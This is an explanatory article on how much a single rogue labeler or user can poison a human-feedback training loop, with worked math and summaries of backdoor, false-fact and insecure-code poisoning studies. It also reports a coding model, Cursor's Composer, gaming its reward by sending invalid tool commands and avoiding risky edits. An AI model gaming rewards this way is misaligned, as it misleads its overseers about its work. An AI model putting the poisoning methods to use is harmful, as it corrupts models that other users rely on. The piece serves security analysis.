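# How much damage one rogue labeler can do in a live human feedback loop

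## How one person's judgments reach the model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI language models, the systems behind chatbots, on people's judgments of their answers. A model trained only to predict internet text tends to continue a question the way a web page might, with stray dates and metadata. Developers want clear, useful replies, which are hard to define with a rule but fairly easy to recognize, so they show people two answers and ask which is better. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the work into three steps: train a model to follow instructions, collect preferences and fit a second model to them, then adjust the first model until its answers score well with the second.

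Labelers, the people who judge the model's outputs, are a mix of paid contractors and ordinary users. Most mean well, but they still often disagree. Occasionally one is a rogue, a labeler whose judgments differ systematically from the others', whether from malice, laziness or sincere conviction. How far a rogue can move the finished model depends first on what the system does with each judgment after the labeler submits it.

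### From a click to a score

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to get red wine out of a wool carpet. The model writes two answers, recommending blotting and cold water in answer A and bleach in answer B. The labeler picks A, and the system stores the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer as one comparison.

Once a labeler has made a comparison, their identity usually has no further effect on training, and the strength of their preference may not either. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how the AI company Anthropic trained an early assistant. Workers could indicate how strong each preference was, but the team used this only to discard the weakest ones and gave every remaining comparison equal weight.

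Next, the developers fit a reward model, which predicts which answers people prefer. It is typically a language model with an added output layer that produces a single number, the reward. The link between rewards and clicks is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired contests. It assumes that every answer has a hidden score r, and that the chance of a labeler preferring A to B depends only on the gap between the two scores:

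P(A preferred to B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B)

Here sigmoid(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), which converts any number to one between 0 and 1. A gap of zero means 50%, a gap of 2.2 means 90%, and a gap of 4.6 means 99%. When Bai and colleagues trained reward models on helpfulness data alone, the percentages predicted this way matched workers' choices very well.

To fit the scores, the developers minimize a loss, a number that says how badly the reward model predicted the clicks. For one comparison the loss is −ln(sigmoid(d)), where d is the reward of the chosen answer minus the reward of the rejected one. The slope of that curve tells how hard the label pulls on the gap, and it works out to

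pull = 1 − sigmoid(d)

which is just the probability that the reward model had given to the opposite click. Say it currently gives A a 90% chance of winning. A labeler who picks A confirms the prediction and pulls with a force of 0.1. A labeler who picks the bleach pulls with 0.9, nine times as hard. At 99% confidence the ratio is 99 to 1.

A label that contradicts the reward model's prediction pulls harder on it than one that agrees, which partly helps a rogue labeler. But if the model predicts A with 90% probability and nine labelers in ten choose A, their nine pulls of 0.1 exactly balance the tenth labeler's pull of 0.9, and the prediction stays at 90%. The reward model can learn the true split of opinion because contrary labels pull harder. An accidental wrong label pulls exactly as hard as a deliberate one.

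This balance assumes that ten people judged the same pair. Often only one person does, and then only labels on similar items can offset a bad vote. Each label changes parameters that the reward model also uses to score other answers, such as those about wine on silk or coffee on cotton, so honest votes on other stains, if there are any, can counter a vote for bleach. Lambert notes that developers also tend to go through the data only once, because repetition makes a reward model memorize its examples. In a single training run, then, each label changes the model once, by an amount that depends on the gap between the two answers' scores at that moment.

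A labeler can produce more than one comparison from a single prompt. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, labelers ranked between four and nine answers to a prompt, which yields 6 to 36 comparisons. The researchers averaged the loss over all the pairs from one prompt, so a ranking of nine answers didn't carry six times the weight of a ranking of four.

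### From the score to the model

Users don't interact with the reward model directly, but it shapes the answers they get through the last step of training. In that step the language model writes answers to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes answers like the high-scoring ones more probable. A label then starts to affect answers to questions the labeler never saw. Bai and colleagues used 137,000 prompts from their dataset at this stage and another 369,000 that a language model had written. No person had judged any answers to those 369,000 prompts before training, so all the scores for those answers came from the reward model.

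A reward model is only reliable on answers that resemble the ones it learned from. If the language model wanders off in search of high scores, it can end up with text that scores well and reads badly. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drift, and maximize

average reward − β × KL(new model ‖ starting model)

Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the starting model's, and β sets how strongly that movement is penalized. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the exact solution. The ideal new model gives each answer its old probability multiplied by e^(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one.

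The damage a rogue labeler can do depends heavily on the penalty weight β. If bad labels shift the reward gap between two answers by 0.2, and training reaches the ideal solution, the odds between those answers change by a factor of 1.2 when β is 1 and by a factor of e², about 7.4, when β is 0.1. A weak penalty can therefore turn a small error in the reward into a large change in behavior, although training may well stop short of the ideal solution.

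Penalties on divergence can be very loose in practice. Bai and colleagues set their penalty coefficient at 0.001. Since the divergence typically stayed below 100, the penalty typically lowered the model's reward by less than 0.1 points, on a scale where a response that scores 2.2 points higher than another is predicted to be preferred 90% of the time. They suspected that they could have done without the penalty. A tight penalty wouldn't filter out false judgments either, because it also limits what the model learns from honest ones.

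### Training without a reward model

Preference training, the general name for learning from comparisons or ratings, does not strictly need a reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, gets rid of it by turning the solution above around. If the ideal model is the starting model multiplied by e^(reward/β), then anyone can read the reward off the two models:

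reward = β × ln(new probability / old probability) + a term that is the same for every answer to the prompt

When two answers are compared, the term their rewards share cancels, leaving the Bradley-Terry loss again, now applied directly to the language model. This loss raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the starting model and lowers that of the rejected one. The weight on each label is still 1 − sigmoid(d), where d is now the chosen answer's implied reward minus the rejected answer's. This weighting gives extra force to labels that contradict the model's implied rewards, but when Rafailov and colleagues tried a version without it, the model could degenerate.

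The result of DPO also depends heavily on the starting model. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, prove that when people disagree about two answers, the model DPO produces can still favor the minority's choice. With a 60/40 split and β at 0.1, it does so if the starting model preferred that answer by more than about 58 to 1. It is therefore hard for a rogue labeler to teach a model something it almost never says, but preserving a habit the model already has takes less than majority support.

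Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), a method from Ethayarajh and colleagues, needs only a thumbs up or thumbs down on a single answer rather than a pair, which suits the buttons under a chatbot's reply. Training compares the answer's log-ratio, ln(new probability / old probability), with a reference point that estimates how far the model has drifted overall. It pushes the log-ratio above that point for a thumbs up and below it for a thumbs down.

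In KTO, a label's pull on the model is proportional to s × (1 − s), where s is sigmoid(β × (log-ratio − reference point)). This product peaks at 0.25 when the answer is at the reference point, falls to 0.09 when s is 0.9 or 0.1, and approaches zero further out, whether the label is a thumbs up or a thumbs down. So the rule that a contrary label pulls hardest fails for KTO. Once training has moved an answer far up or down, contrary and confirming labels pull equally, and both pull weakly. Ethayarajh and colleagues see this as a possible benefit, since a label that clashes badly with the model may be wrong. But the method can also ignore labels that are right and hard to learn. And for a rogue labeler, the product is still at its full 0.25 on any matter that training hasn't touched yet.

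### Fixed datasets and live loops

This process can happen in a single round, in which labelers judge answers from the starting model and the developers train only after collecting all the judgments. A rogue labeler in this setup never sees how their judgments affected the model.

In a live feedback loop, people judge the model's answers, the developers use those judgments to update the model, and people then judge the updated model's answers. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (Li, Oh and Li, 2025) describes each round in three steps: fit the reward model to all comparisons so far, update the language model under the drift penalty, then gather comparisons on the updated model's answers and add them to the data. Because comparisons are never removed, a label from the first week is still in the data in the fifth, and it influences the reward model again each time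 the developers refit it from scratch.

Anthropic's work is an early documented case of a live human feedback loop. Over about five weeks in the final phase of the project, Bai and colleagues deployed new models roughly once a week and collected 22,000 comparisons of their answers, all about helpfulness. This added about 4,400 comparisons a week to the roughly 140,000 the team already had. In each round, the team trained fresh models on a mix of new and old data. In a controlled test with two datasets of equal size, workers clearly preferred the model whose data came partly from the loop.

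According to *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Meta's Llama 2 also went through a roughly weekly cycle, and Meta kept 1.5 million open-source comparisons in the mixture throughout. Lambert says a contract with a data vendor normally runs in weekly batches, typically over six weeks. AI systems now supply many of the judgments that people used to give, but Lambert says the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

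Feedback loops differ in how often they update the models and in whether they restart from the original parameters each time. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, compares several designs. The periodic version gathers 400 batches of 64 choices, 25,600 in all, then returns to the original parameters and retrains on everything collected so far. The online version updates both models after each batch of 64 and never restarts. With a further refinement, it needed fewer than 20,000 simulated labels to match offline training on 200,000.

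In these experiments, the drift penalty pulls the model toward an anchor, which is a moving average of the model's own recent versions. The anchor has a limited effect in the periodic design because every round starts over from the same place. In the online design, a steady push in one direction moves the anchor too, so the penalty limits how fast the model drifts but sets no fixed limit on how far.

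If a rogue labeler's false labels make a certain kind of answer more common, that kind also appears more often in the next round of comparisons. The rogue can then see that the first attempt worked and reward the same kind of answer again. But honest labelers also see more of these answers, so they have more chances to vote them down. It isn't obvious from the mechanism alone which effect is larger.

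### Who the rogue might be, and what they can touch

A malicious labeler lies in order to change the model. This is a form of poisoning, which means putting false or hostile data into training to alter the result. The 2023 survey *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the example of a worker who prefers the harmful answer whenever a certain phrase appears in the conversation. If the model learns the pattern, the phrase becomes a backdoor, a hidden trigger for bad behavior. According to the survey, it was unclear at the time how feasible such attacks were.

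Carelessness is more common than deliberate sabotage. Pay per item rewards speed, and some workers have a chatbot do the job. Someone who clicks at random adds noise to the data, but someone who always picks the longer answer, because it looks like more effort, pushes the model toward longer answers.

Strategic labelers also lie, but only to get a model that suits their own taste. For example, a labeler might want slightly more cautious answers and expect everyone else to vote for bolder ones. Reporting that mild preference honestly may achieve little, so the labeler votes for the most cautious answer every time, even when it is plainly worse.

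Idiosyncratic labelers honestly report unusual opinions. In the data, they can look the same as strategic labelers. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out that standard methods treat their disagreement as noise, so the majority wins even where the minority had a reason to disagree.

What any of these people can do also depends on their access. A paid worker often judges whatever items the developer assigns, and can't decide to spend the day on one topic. A user writes the prompts. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, define this position precisely: the user chooses the prompt and the vote, while the text of the answer always comes from the model. (Many earlier studies of poisoned preference data gave the attacker control of the answer text as well, which is a much stronger position than any button on a chat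 page provides.)

Real projects mix the roles of user and paid labeler. For InstructGPT, many prompts came from OpenAI's customers, with a cap of 200 per user, while hired contractors compared the responses. Customers didn't judge the responses, and a contractor with unusual preferences had limited control over the prompts. At Anthropic, the same paid workers filled both roles, writing messages on any subject they liked and choosing the better responses. The company checked the quality of their writing but did not filter them by how often they agreed with anyone else.

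### A running example

Suppose a training run uses 20,000 comparisons, split evenly among 100 labelers, with one label per comparison. One labeler, R, is the rogue. R supplies 200 labels, 1% of the total, and nobody else judges those comparisons. Two honest labelers who judged the same comparison would agree 73% of the time.

The 73% is realistic. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the labelers who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and a separate group of labelers agreed 77% of the time. Anthropic's researchers and their workers agreed only about 63% of the time. The 1% is, if anything, low, because early in Anthropic's project about 20 workers produced about 80% of the data, an average of 4% each.

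How often is an honest labeler right? Assume that every pair has a better answer and that each honest labeler finds it with the same probability p, independently of the others. Two of them agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.73

and p comes out at about 0.84. An honest person in R's chair would then get about 32 of 200 items wrong. If R clicks at random the number is 100, and if R picks the worse answer every time it is 200. The other 99 labelers, all honest, contribute nearly 3,200 wrong labels between them. So a full-time saboteur adds roughly 170 errors to a pile that was already large, though honest errors of this kind scatter in all directions and R's may all point the same way.

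The 84% depends heavily on its assumptions. People share blind spots, so their mistakes can coincide, and items differ in difficulty. The same 73% would result if honest labelers agreed perfectly on 46% of the items and split evenly on the other 54%, where neither answer is really better. R would then face unanimous honest labelers on nearly half the items. On the rest, R would have no majority to overcome and could vote consistently while the honest votes were effectively random.

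## The case that other people's labels outweigh one rogue

In the running example, R supplies 200 of the 20,000 labels. People who worry little about R argue that such a small share can have only a small effect, and that the other labelers' random errors cancel out, leaving a clear signal that R would have to overcome. They add that the penalty for drift keeps each update small, and that developers test each new version before releasing it.

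### How far 200 labels can push

A vote for bleach and a vote for blotting pull the score gap in opposite directions, and the sizes of the two pulls always add up to 1, such as 0.9 and 0.1. Replacing an honest vote with a false one therefore changes the total pull by 1, however confident the reward model is.

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) builds on this fact for DPO. It uses log-linear models, which are simplified language models that describe each answer by a fixed list of numbers, called features, and learn only how much weight to give each one. In such a model, flipping a label shifts the gradient (the direction and size of the training step) by the same amount whatever the model currently predicts. A rogue who flips K labels out of N therefore moves the average gradient by at most 2βK/N, where β is the weight of the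 drift penalty. For R, that limit is a hundredth of what it would be if the data held a single label and that label was flipped.

The other labelers each pick the better answer about 84% of the time, so 100 honest votes on similar questions should split roughly 84 to 16, give or take 4. With 10,000 votes, the labelers still make errors, but those errors add little uncertainty to the result. The split is about 8,400 to 1,600, give or take 37, which is less than half a percentage point.

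If R votes on the same sorts of question as everyone else and always picks the worse answer, the share of votes for the better answer drops from 84% to 83%. The gap between the two answers' Bradley-Terry scores shrinks from 1.65 to 1.59. R would have to supply about 40% of all the labels for the worse answer to win.

The protection here comes from the honest majority, and the drift penalty adds less than its place in the argument suggests. When β is 1, the ideal new model multiplies its old odds on the better answer by 4.9 instead of 5.2. When β is 0.1, it multiplies them by about 8 million instead of 15 million, and the better answer almost certainly wins either way. In a live loop whose anchor moves along with the model, the penalty can give someone time to notice the drift.

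### A backdoor that faded in the second stage

*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) provides some of the best support for this view. It tested whether a hostile labeler could plant a backdoor, a secret phrase that switches off refusals, in a model trained to refuse harmful requests. Rando and Tramèr took about 42,500 comparisons published by Anthropic, in which workers had picked the less harmful of two answers, and altered some of them by adding the phrase to the prompt and reversing the label. They then trained reward models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and used the smaller ones to train chat models of both sizes.

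Altering 0.5% of the data, 212 comparisons, was enough to corrupt the reward model. Before the poisoning, the smaller model scored the less harmful answer higher in 73% of test pairs, with or without the phrase. Afterward it did so 74.5% of the time on ordinary prompts but only 42.5% of the time when the phrase was present, so with the phrase it favored the more harmful answer more often than not. The larger model fell from 76% to 45%. R has 1% of the labels, which is more than the 0.5% altered here.

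The chat models held out much longer. Below 5% they generally went on refusing, phrase or no phrase. At 5%, roughly 2,100 comparisons, the backdoor appeared in both sizes of model, and at 10% it was stronger. A rate of 3% was enough if the researchers ran the final training stage for two passes instead of one, or if they put all the false labels on a single harmful subject, although the effect then mostly stayed within that subject. (Studies of other attacks have found other thresholds.)

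A corrupted reward model can still produce a fairly healthy chat model because the attacker has less control over policy training, the stage that adjusts the chat model itself. The attacker writes prompts and labels answers while the reward model is learning, but can't choose or label the new answers generated in policy training. Training reinforces the harmful behavior only if the chat model happens to write a harmful answer to a prompt containing the phrase and the reward model scores that answer above the harmless alternatives. At a poisoning rate of 1%, only one prompt in a hundred contains the phrase. Rando and Tramèr point out that more poison makes the reward model more confident in its error and gives the chat model more chances to produce the behavior that earns the reward.

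They also suspect that RLHF resists poisoning because it already has to cope with labelers who often disagree.

Rando and Tramèr's setup may even have favored the attacker, because it used the same prompts to train the reward model and the policy. In Anthropic's own project, a language model wrote nearly three-quarters of the prompts for policy training, so a worker who wrote 5% of the rest would have written only about 1.4% of the total. That should make the backdoor harder to plant, though they didn't test it.

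Still, 5% is a poor candidate for a safe limit, because the 20 or so busiest workers early in Anthropic's project averaged 4% of the data each. Rando and Tramèr call reaching 5% likely impractical for an attacker, which is fair if a large crowd of labelers shares the work equally. The filter also depends on the attacker never judging the trained model's new answers, which the attacker does in a live loop. Honest labelers see new answers too, but they have no reason to type the secret phrase. Rando and Tramèr worked from a fixed dataset, and they note that an attack might go differently with online data collection.

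### What the theorems guarantee

Theory also supports this case, though the support is easy to overstate. In *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025) study how many comparisons an attacker must add to a clean dataset for training to end close to a target policy. A policy specifies how likely the model is to give each answer to each prompt. The attacker cannot change existing comparisons, but knows the clean data, the starting model and the training method, and can construct a pair of answers with any difference in features. The models are log-linear, and the rewards are weighted sums of features.

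For RLHF without a drift penalty, Nika and colleagues construct an attack that succeeds with no more than

(2n + λ) × C / 0.28

added comparisons, rounded up. Here n is the number of clean comparisons, λ is the strength of a penalty that keeps the reward model's weights small, and C grows with the number of prompts and answers and with the margin by which the target has to win. If the developer collects twice as many clean comparisons and C stays the same, this number roughly doubles. Their corresponding formula for DPO also grows in proportion to n.

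Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, take this to mean that an attacker's poisoned set must grow in proportion to the clean one. But the formula is only an upper bound on how many added comparisons an attacker needs, so a better attack might need fewer.

Nika and colleagues prove a lower bound only for DPO. Apart from rounding, the attacker needs at least

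(λ / 0.28) × (D − t)² − n

added comparisons, where D is the distance between the target's weights and the starting model's, t is an allowance for landing near the target instead of exactly on it, and λ now penalizes distance from the starting model. The first term gives the drift penalty some formal backing, since a stronger penalty or a more distant target raises the attacker's cost. But n enters with a minus sign, so more clean data makes the guarantee weaker. With λ at 1 and 20,000 clean comparisons, the bound is below zero unless D exceeds about 75. Nika and colleagues acknowledge the problem, and reply that real attackers often want something very far from the starting model.

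Yang and colleagues prove a lower bound that better supports the majority view. Their attacker flips existing labels. If training reached the attacker's target, the clean labels would still pull it back toward the honest result with a combined strength G. Each flip cancels at most 2β of that pull, so hitting the target exactly takes at least G/(2β) flips. Since G is a sum over the whole dataset, collecting twice as many labels with the same mix of opinions roughly doubles both G and the minimum number of flips. A rogue limited to 200 labels therefore falls further short of that minimum as the dataset grows.

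A real labeler knows far less than the attackers in these proofs and can't design answers to suit the attack, so in those respects the theorems overstate a rogue's power. But they count the flips needed to reach a whole target policy, and a target close to the honest result has a small G and may need few flips. Someone who only wants the model to recommend bleach for wool has to overcome just the labels that bear on wool stains, and there may be few of those.

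### A coding model retrained every five hours

Cursor, which made a code editor with AI built in, ran live feedback loops on a scale that makes one person's share of the feedback tiny. SpaceX bought the company in August 2026 (Cursor, 2026), and the product became Grok Build in November (Bonifacic, 2026).

An early loop trained Tab, a model that suggests the next edit while a programmer types. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) reports that Tab handled over 400 million requests a day, and that it took 1.5 to 2 hours to roll out a version and collect data for the next training step. A programmer who triggered 10,000 requests in a day would account for about one in 40,000 of that day's requests.

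They illustrate the reward with a simplified rule that gives 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. Under this rule, a suggestion is worth showing if users accept it more than 25% of the time. Suppose honest programmers accept a certain kind of suggestion 30% of the time. Saboteurs who reject everything could suppress it only if they cast more than a sixth of the votes. If the honest rate were 25.1%, they would need less than half a percent of the votes, but losing such a marginal suggestion would matter little. The trained model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with a 28% higher acceptance rate.

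By March 2026 Cursor was using a similar method on Composer, a model that carries out whole coding tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a cycle of about five hours, so Cursor could release a new version several times a day. Users worked with the current version, the system converted their reactions into rewards, training adjusted all the model's weights, and the company tested the new version before releasing it.

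Each cycle used billions of tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. Users' reactions are noisy, and Jackson and colleagues found that training needed large batches to make progress. To affect the model, a rogue labeler's reactions would have to stand out from that noise.

Cursor measured the gains with A/B tests, which give different users different versions. For Composer 1.5, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and the wait for a response fell by 10.3%. If it takes billions of tokens a cycle to change averages like these by two or three percent, one hostile user probably can't change them much.

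The failures that Jackson and colleagues report came from the reward rule. The system originally discarded examples in which Composer sent an invalid command to a tool, such as a file reader, so Composer learned to avoid negative rewards by sending invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Edits became rarer until staff noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the rule. More data would not have fixed either problem, because all of it would have passed through the same faulty rule.

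Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are a safeguard. People with work to do won't tolerate a model that cheats, so every attempt to cheat ends up as a kind of bug report. That is plausible for users who want the model to improve, but Jackson and colleagues don't mention hostile users.

### Tests before release

Before releasing a version of Composer, Cursor ran it on sets of test tasks, including its own CursorBench, to check for results significantly worse than before. This should stop a clumsy saboteur, because making the model worse at coding in general would also lower its test scores, and the company could hold that version back.

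Narrow damage is harder to detect. Suppose a test has 1,000 tasks and the model normally passes 700. Its answers vary from run to run, so the score can move by about a percentage point by chance, and a developer can't block every release that scores slightly lower. If five of the tasks concern the rogue's chosen subject and the model now fails all five, the score drops by half a point at most. A backdoor may not lower the score at all. When Rando and Tramèr altered 10% of their data, the reward models' accuracy on ordinary comparisons changed by no more than about 1.5 points.

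Frequent releases can also hide a gradual decline. A five-hour cycle allows more than 30 versions a week. If the developer compares each version only with its predecessor, a loss of 0.1 points per version never looks like a regression, but it adds up to about 3 points in a week. Also comparing every version with a fixed older one would reveal the decline. If the loop keeps all past labels, holding back a bad version still leaves the false ones in the data for the next version.

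### What the majority has to be like

The 40% threshold is based on the assumptions that honest labelers err independently and that R acts alone. Ten rogues with R's workload who agree on a plan would together supply 10% of the labels, twice the rate at which Rando and Tramèr's backdoor survived policy training. Even without conspiring, workers who hand their judging to the same chatbot will tend to make the same mistakes, and collecting more of their labels won't cancel those out.

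The harm also has to be something that general tests measure, which rules out secret phrases and most narrow subjects.

The pool also has to be large where the rogue is active. Cursor's was large because a single model served all its users, but Jackson and colleagues were also exploring versions of Composer tailored to particular organizations. In a firm with 50 programmers who use the tool equally, each would supply 2% of the feedback, twice R's share.

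## The case that one user can change the model for everyone

Honest labelers can outvote a rogue only on topics they also rate. Suppose a rogue wants a chatbot to say that the wag, a made-up animal, lives in the jungles of Africa. Hardly anyone else will ever rate an answer about wags. The rogue's local share, the fraction of labels on a topic that come from the rogue, is then close to 100%, even if millions of people rate answers about other topics.

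Hilel and colleagues, most of them at MIT, built an attack on this weakness that requires only an ordinary user's access. These users had seemed fairly harmless, partly because they can reward only what the model already says. Earlier research had also suggested that preference training changes a model's tone and readiness to refuse but has little effect on its factual knowledge.

### How a chance answer becomes a habit

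A model that knows nothing about wags won't place them in the jungle unprompted, so at first the user has nothing to upvote. The user gets around this by writing two statements, one false and one harmless, and asking the model to repeat one of them at random. The user clicks thumbs up when the model repeats the false statement and thumbs down when it repeats the harmless one.

Hilel and colleagues give three conditions for this feedback to work. The prompt should resemble the question other people will later ask, so that a change in the answer to one carries over to the other. The model should produce the false answer reasonably often, because otherwise the user rarely gets to reward it. But the model shouldn't already produce that answer every time, because then training can't make it more likely.

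A short calculation shows why an even choice suits the attacker best. Let p be the probability that the model picks the false statement, and let p = sigmoid(d), where d is the gap between the two statements' scores. A thumbs up on the false statement raises d in proportion to 1 − p, and the user gets to give one with probability p. A thumbs down on the harmless statement raises d in proportion to p, and the chance of that is 1 − p. At the start of training KTO gives both kinds of rating the same weight, so the average push per rating is proportional to

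p × (1 − p) + (1 − p) × p = 2p(1 − p)

This is 0.5 when p is 50%, about 0.02 when p is 1%, and zero when the model always gives the false answer. Each rating therefore has about 25 times as much effect when the two answers are equally likely as when one of them appears only 1% of the time. If the user upvoted both statements, the two terms would have opposite signs and cancel, so the user influences the model only by choosing which of its randomly sampled answers to reward.

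Real models choose evenly enough for this purpose. Hilel and colleagues report on a conference poster that Zephyr-7B (a small open model) produced the false statement 68% of the time, compared with 47% for Qwen 2.5 and 43% for GPT-5 (a commercial model from OpenAI). By the formula above, each rate gives at least 87% of the maximum push.

So far the model has learned only to favor the false statement when someone offers it the choice. The change also has to spread to plain questions such as "What is a wag?", and the first condition matters here. Some spread is likely because the same parameters produce both answers. A stronger version of the attack encourages it by putting the plain question at the end of the hostile prompt.

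### What 200 hostile ratings did

The experiments used two open models with 7 billion parameters each. The basic setup had 2,000 training examples, of which 200 were hostile and 1,800 came from UltraFeedback, a standard collection of rated answers. R, the rogue in the running example, also supplies 200 labels, but out of 20,000. Hilel and colleagues trained with KTO for a single pass of about 60 updates, which took less than an hour on one H100 chip.

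The main test, which was multiple choice, paired a false statement with a harmless one and counted the attack as successful whenever the model gave the false one the higher probability. Before the attack, the model gave the false statement about the invented animal the higher probability 5% of the time. Afterward it did so 51% of the time, or 65% with the plain question added to the hostile prompts. A model with no preference would score about 50%, so the weaker attack may have done more to remove the model's preference for the harmless statement than to make it favor the false one.

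For comparison, the researchers also wrote hostile answers directly into the training data, which reached 97%. Working through the chat page reduced the attack's effect by about a third.

The attack also worked on real subjects. Hilel and colleagues invented four pieces of financial news, including a 9% one-day fall in the S&P 500 and an emergency interest rate rise by the Federal Reserve. The model's preference for the false news rose from 34% to 80.7% (86.7% in the poster). The 34% is high for a model before any attack, which the researchers attribute to small models' tendency to make things up.

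A third attack used hostile ratings to promote code that contacts a cryptocurrency exchange without checking the site's security certificate, which would let someone intercepting the traffic read or alter it. In the 2025 version of the study, a set of 5,000 examples, 40% of them hostile, raised the preference for insecure code from at most 3% to 53%. The 2026 revision also tested answers that the models wrote freely, and 60% of the code answers contained the flaw. This result is the most worrying because it measures what a programmer would receive.

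None of this changed the models' general ability much. On TinyMMLU, a shortened exam covering many school and university subjects, they scored around 60%, compared with 63.2% before training.

### False facts rarely appeared in written answers

The attack worked much less well when the model had to write its own answer, and the false facts mostly did not appear. The highest rate was 16%, which required 5,000 hostile examples in a set of 10,000. The poster's figures for large training sets are lower, at 11% for the invented animal and 8% for the false news.

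The low rates don't seem to be the result of strict grading. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, gave each answer two scores between 0 and 1, one for stating the false claim and one for subtler signs of influence. The first score made up 70% of the total and the second 30%, and an answer counted as poisoned if its total was at least 0.4. An answer with the top score for subtler signs could therefore count as poisoned with only a faint trace of the claim itself.

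The more likely explanation is that getting a model to prefer a statement is much easier than getting it to produce one. Suppose that a model asked about wags has a 0.1% chance of writing the false sentence, a 0.05% chance of writing the harmless sentence in the test, and a 99.85% chance of writing something the test doesn't offer as an option. The attack would succeed on the multiple-choice test because the false sentence is more likely than the harmless one, but only one in a thousand users who asked about wags would see it.

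The training settings also differed. For the written answers, Hilel and colleagues cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, to a fifth of its usual value and made three passes through the data instead of one, because KTO could otherwise make the model collapse. The impressive multiple-choice scores therefore come from training with larger steps, and possibly from models that no company would release. TinyMMLU can't rule that out, since it is also a multiple-choice test.

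The attack may have worked for insecure code but not for false facts because the insecure code required a smaller change to the model's output. The insecure version differs from ordinary code by one short setting, while a false fact requires a different answer from the first few words. This explanation fits the results, but it is a guess, because the study covers only one kind of security flaw.

The attack was also much weaker under DPO. The model chose false answers on 11% of the multiple-choice questions and gave them in 5% of its written answers. Hilel and colleagues call this comparable to KTO, and conclude in their revised abstract that the vulnerability isn't specific to one training method. That is defensible for written answers, where the attack also did poorly under KTO. But on multiple-choice questions, 11% is far below the 65% under KTO and not far above the 5% that the original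 model scored on the invented animal.

### How much honest feedback was there to overcome?

The 1,800 ordinary examples were included to dilute the hostile ones, but they did very little to counteract them. They came from UltraFeedback, which Zephyr's developers had already used to train the model. Hilel and colleagues chose the dataset partly for this reason, expecting it to leave the model's existing behavior mostly unchanged. Few if any of the ordinary examples would have contradicted a claim about wags or a sudden market crash.

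This is realistic for an invented animal but not for the S&P 500, because many people ask about the stock market and some of them would give a false report of a crash a thumbs down. A rogue user's best targets are therefore subjects that other people rarely ask about, which also limits the harm. But an obscure subject, such as a small company's reputation or the security settings for little-used software, can still matter a great deal to a few people.

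The researchers generated the hostile examples with a program rather than having one user click ratings on a chat page. A real user who rated both kinds of answer would need 200 prompts to produce 200 ratings. On a site that used only thumbs-up clicks, GPT-5's rate of 43% would raise that to about 465 prompts. Those would take under three hours at 20 seconds each. One person would need several days to produce the 5,000 hostile examples behind the 16% figure, or could use a simple script and a handful of accounts.

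### From a 7B model to a commercial chatbot

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a test of the whole attack on a commercial system or an independent replication on small models. Hilel and colleagues acknowledge that companies may already have filters that stop the attack. They contacted the major providers, but none seems to have replied publicly. Several steps of the attack can be checked against what is known about real products.

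Companies collect users' ratings. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, people who have opted out of training can still send feedback on ChatGPT's answers. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* explains that when a user rates an answer, the company stores the entire conversation for up to five years and may train models on it.

Access to the entire conversation should help a filter, because hundreds of near-identical requests to pick between two sentences look odd. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) proposes watching for unusual rates and patterns of feedback. But Anthropic unlinks feedback from the user's ID before using it. This protects privacy, but a training team working only from the de-linked data can't easily tell whether 200 ratings came from 200 people or from one. The company could still cap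 each user's ratings before removing the link, though its policy doesn't mention a cap.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes in unusual detail how Meta trained a reward model on the "Love" reactions that users left on its chatbot's answers. The researchers did no major filtering and deliberately kept hostile examples in the data, relying on a separate safety reward to prevent unsafe behavior. Users reacted to only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages, so 200 reactions are as many as 200,000 messages would normally produce. In such a system, a user who reacts often has far more influence than their share of the conversations would suggest.

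Even so, a false fact would probably not have survived Meta's training. The dataset held a million examples, 100,000 of them with a Love reaction, so 200 hostile reactions would have made up 0.2% of the positive ones. The reward model was also poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones, and Meta considered it useful only for tone and style. When Meta trained the chatbot, it gave the Love reward a weight of 0.1 or 0.3, compared with 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety.

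The higher weight changed the chatbot's tone. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a Love reaction. At the higher weight, the share of the chatbot's replies containing the word rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and in some conversations it said goodbye over and over. Training had amplified a modest pattern in the ratings. But that pattern came from a great many users, and Han and colleagues didn't test how many it would take to create one on purpose.

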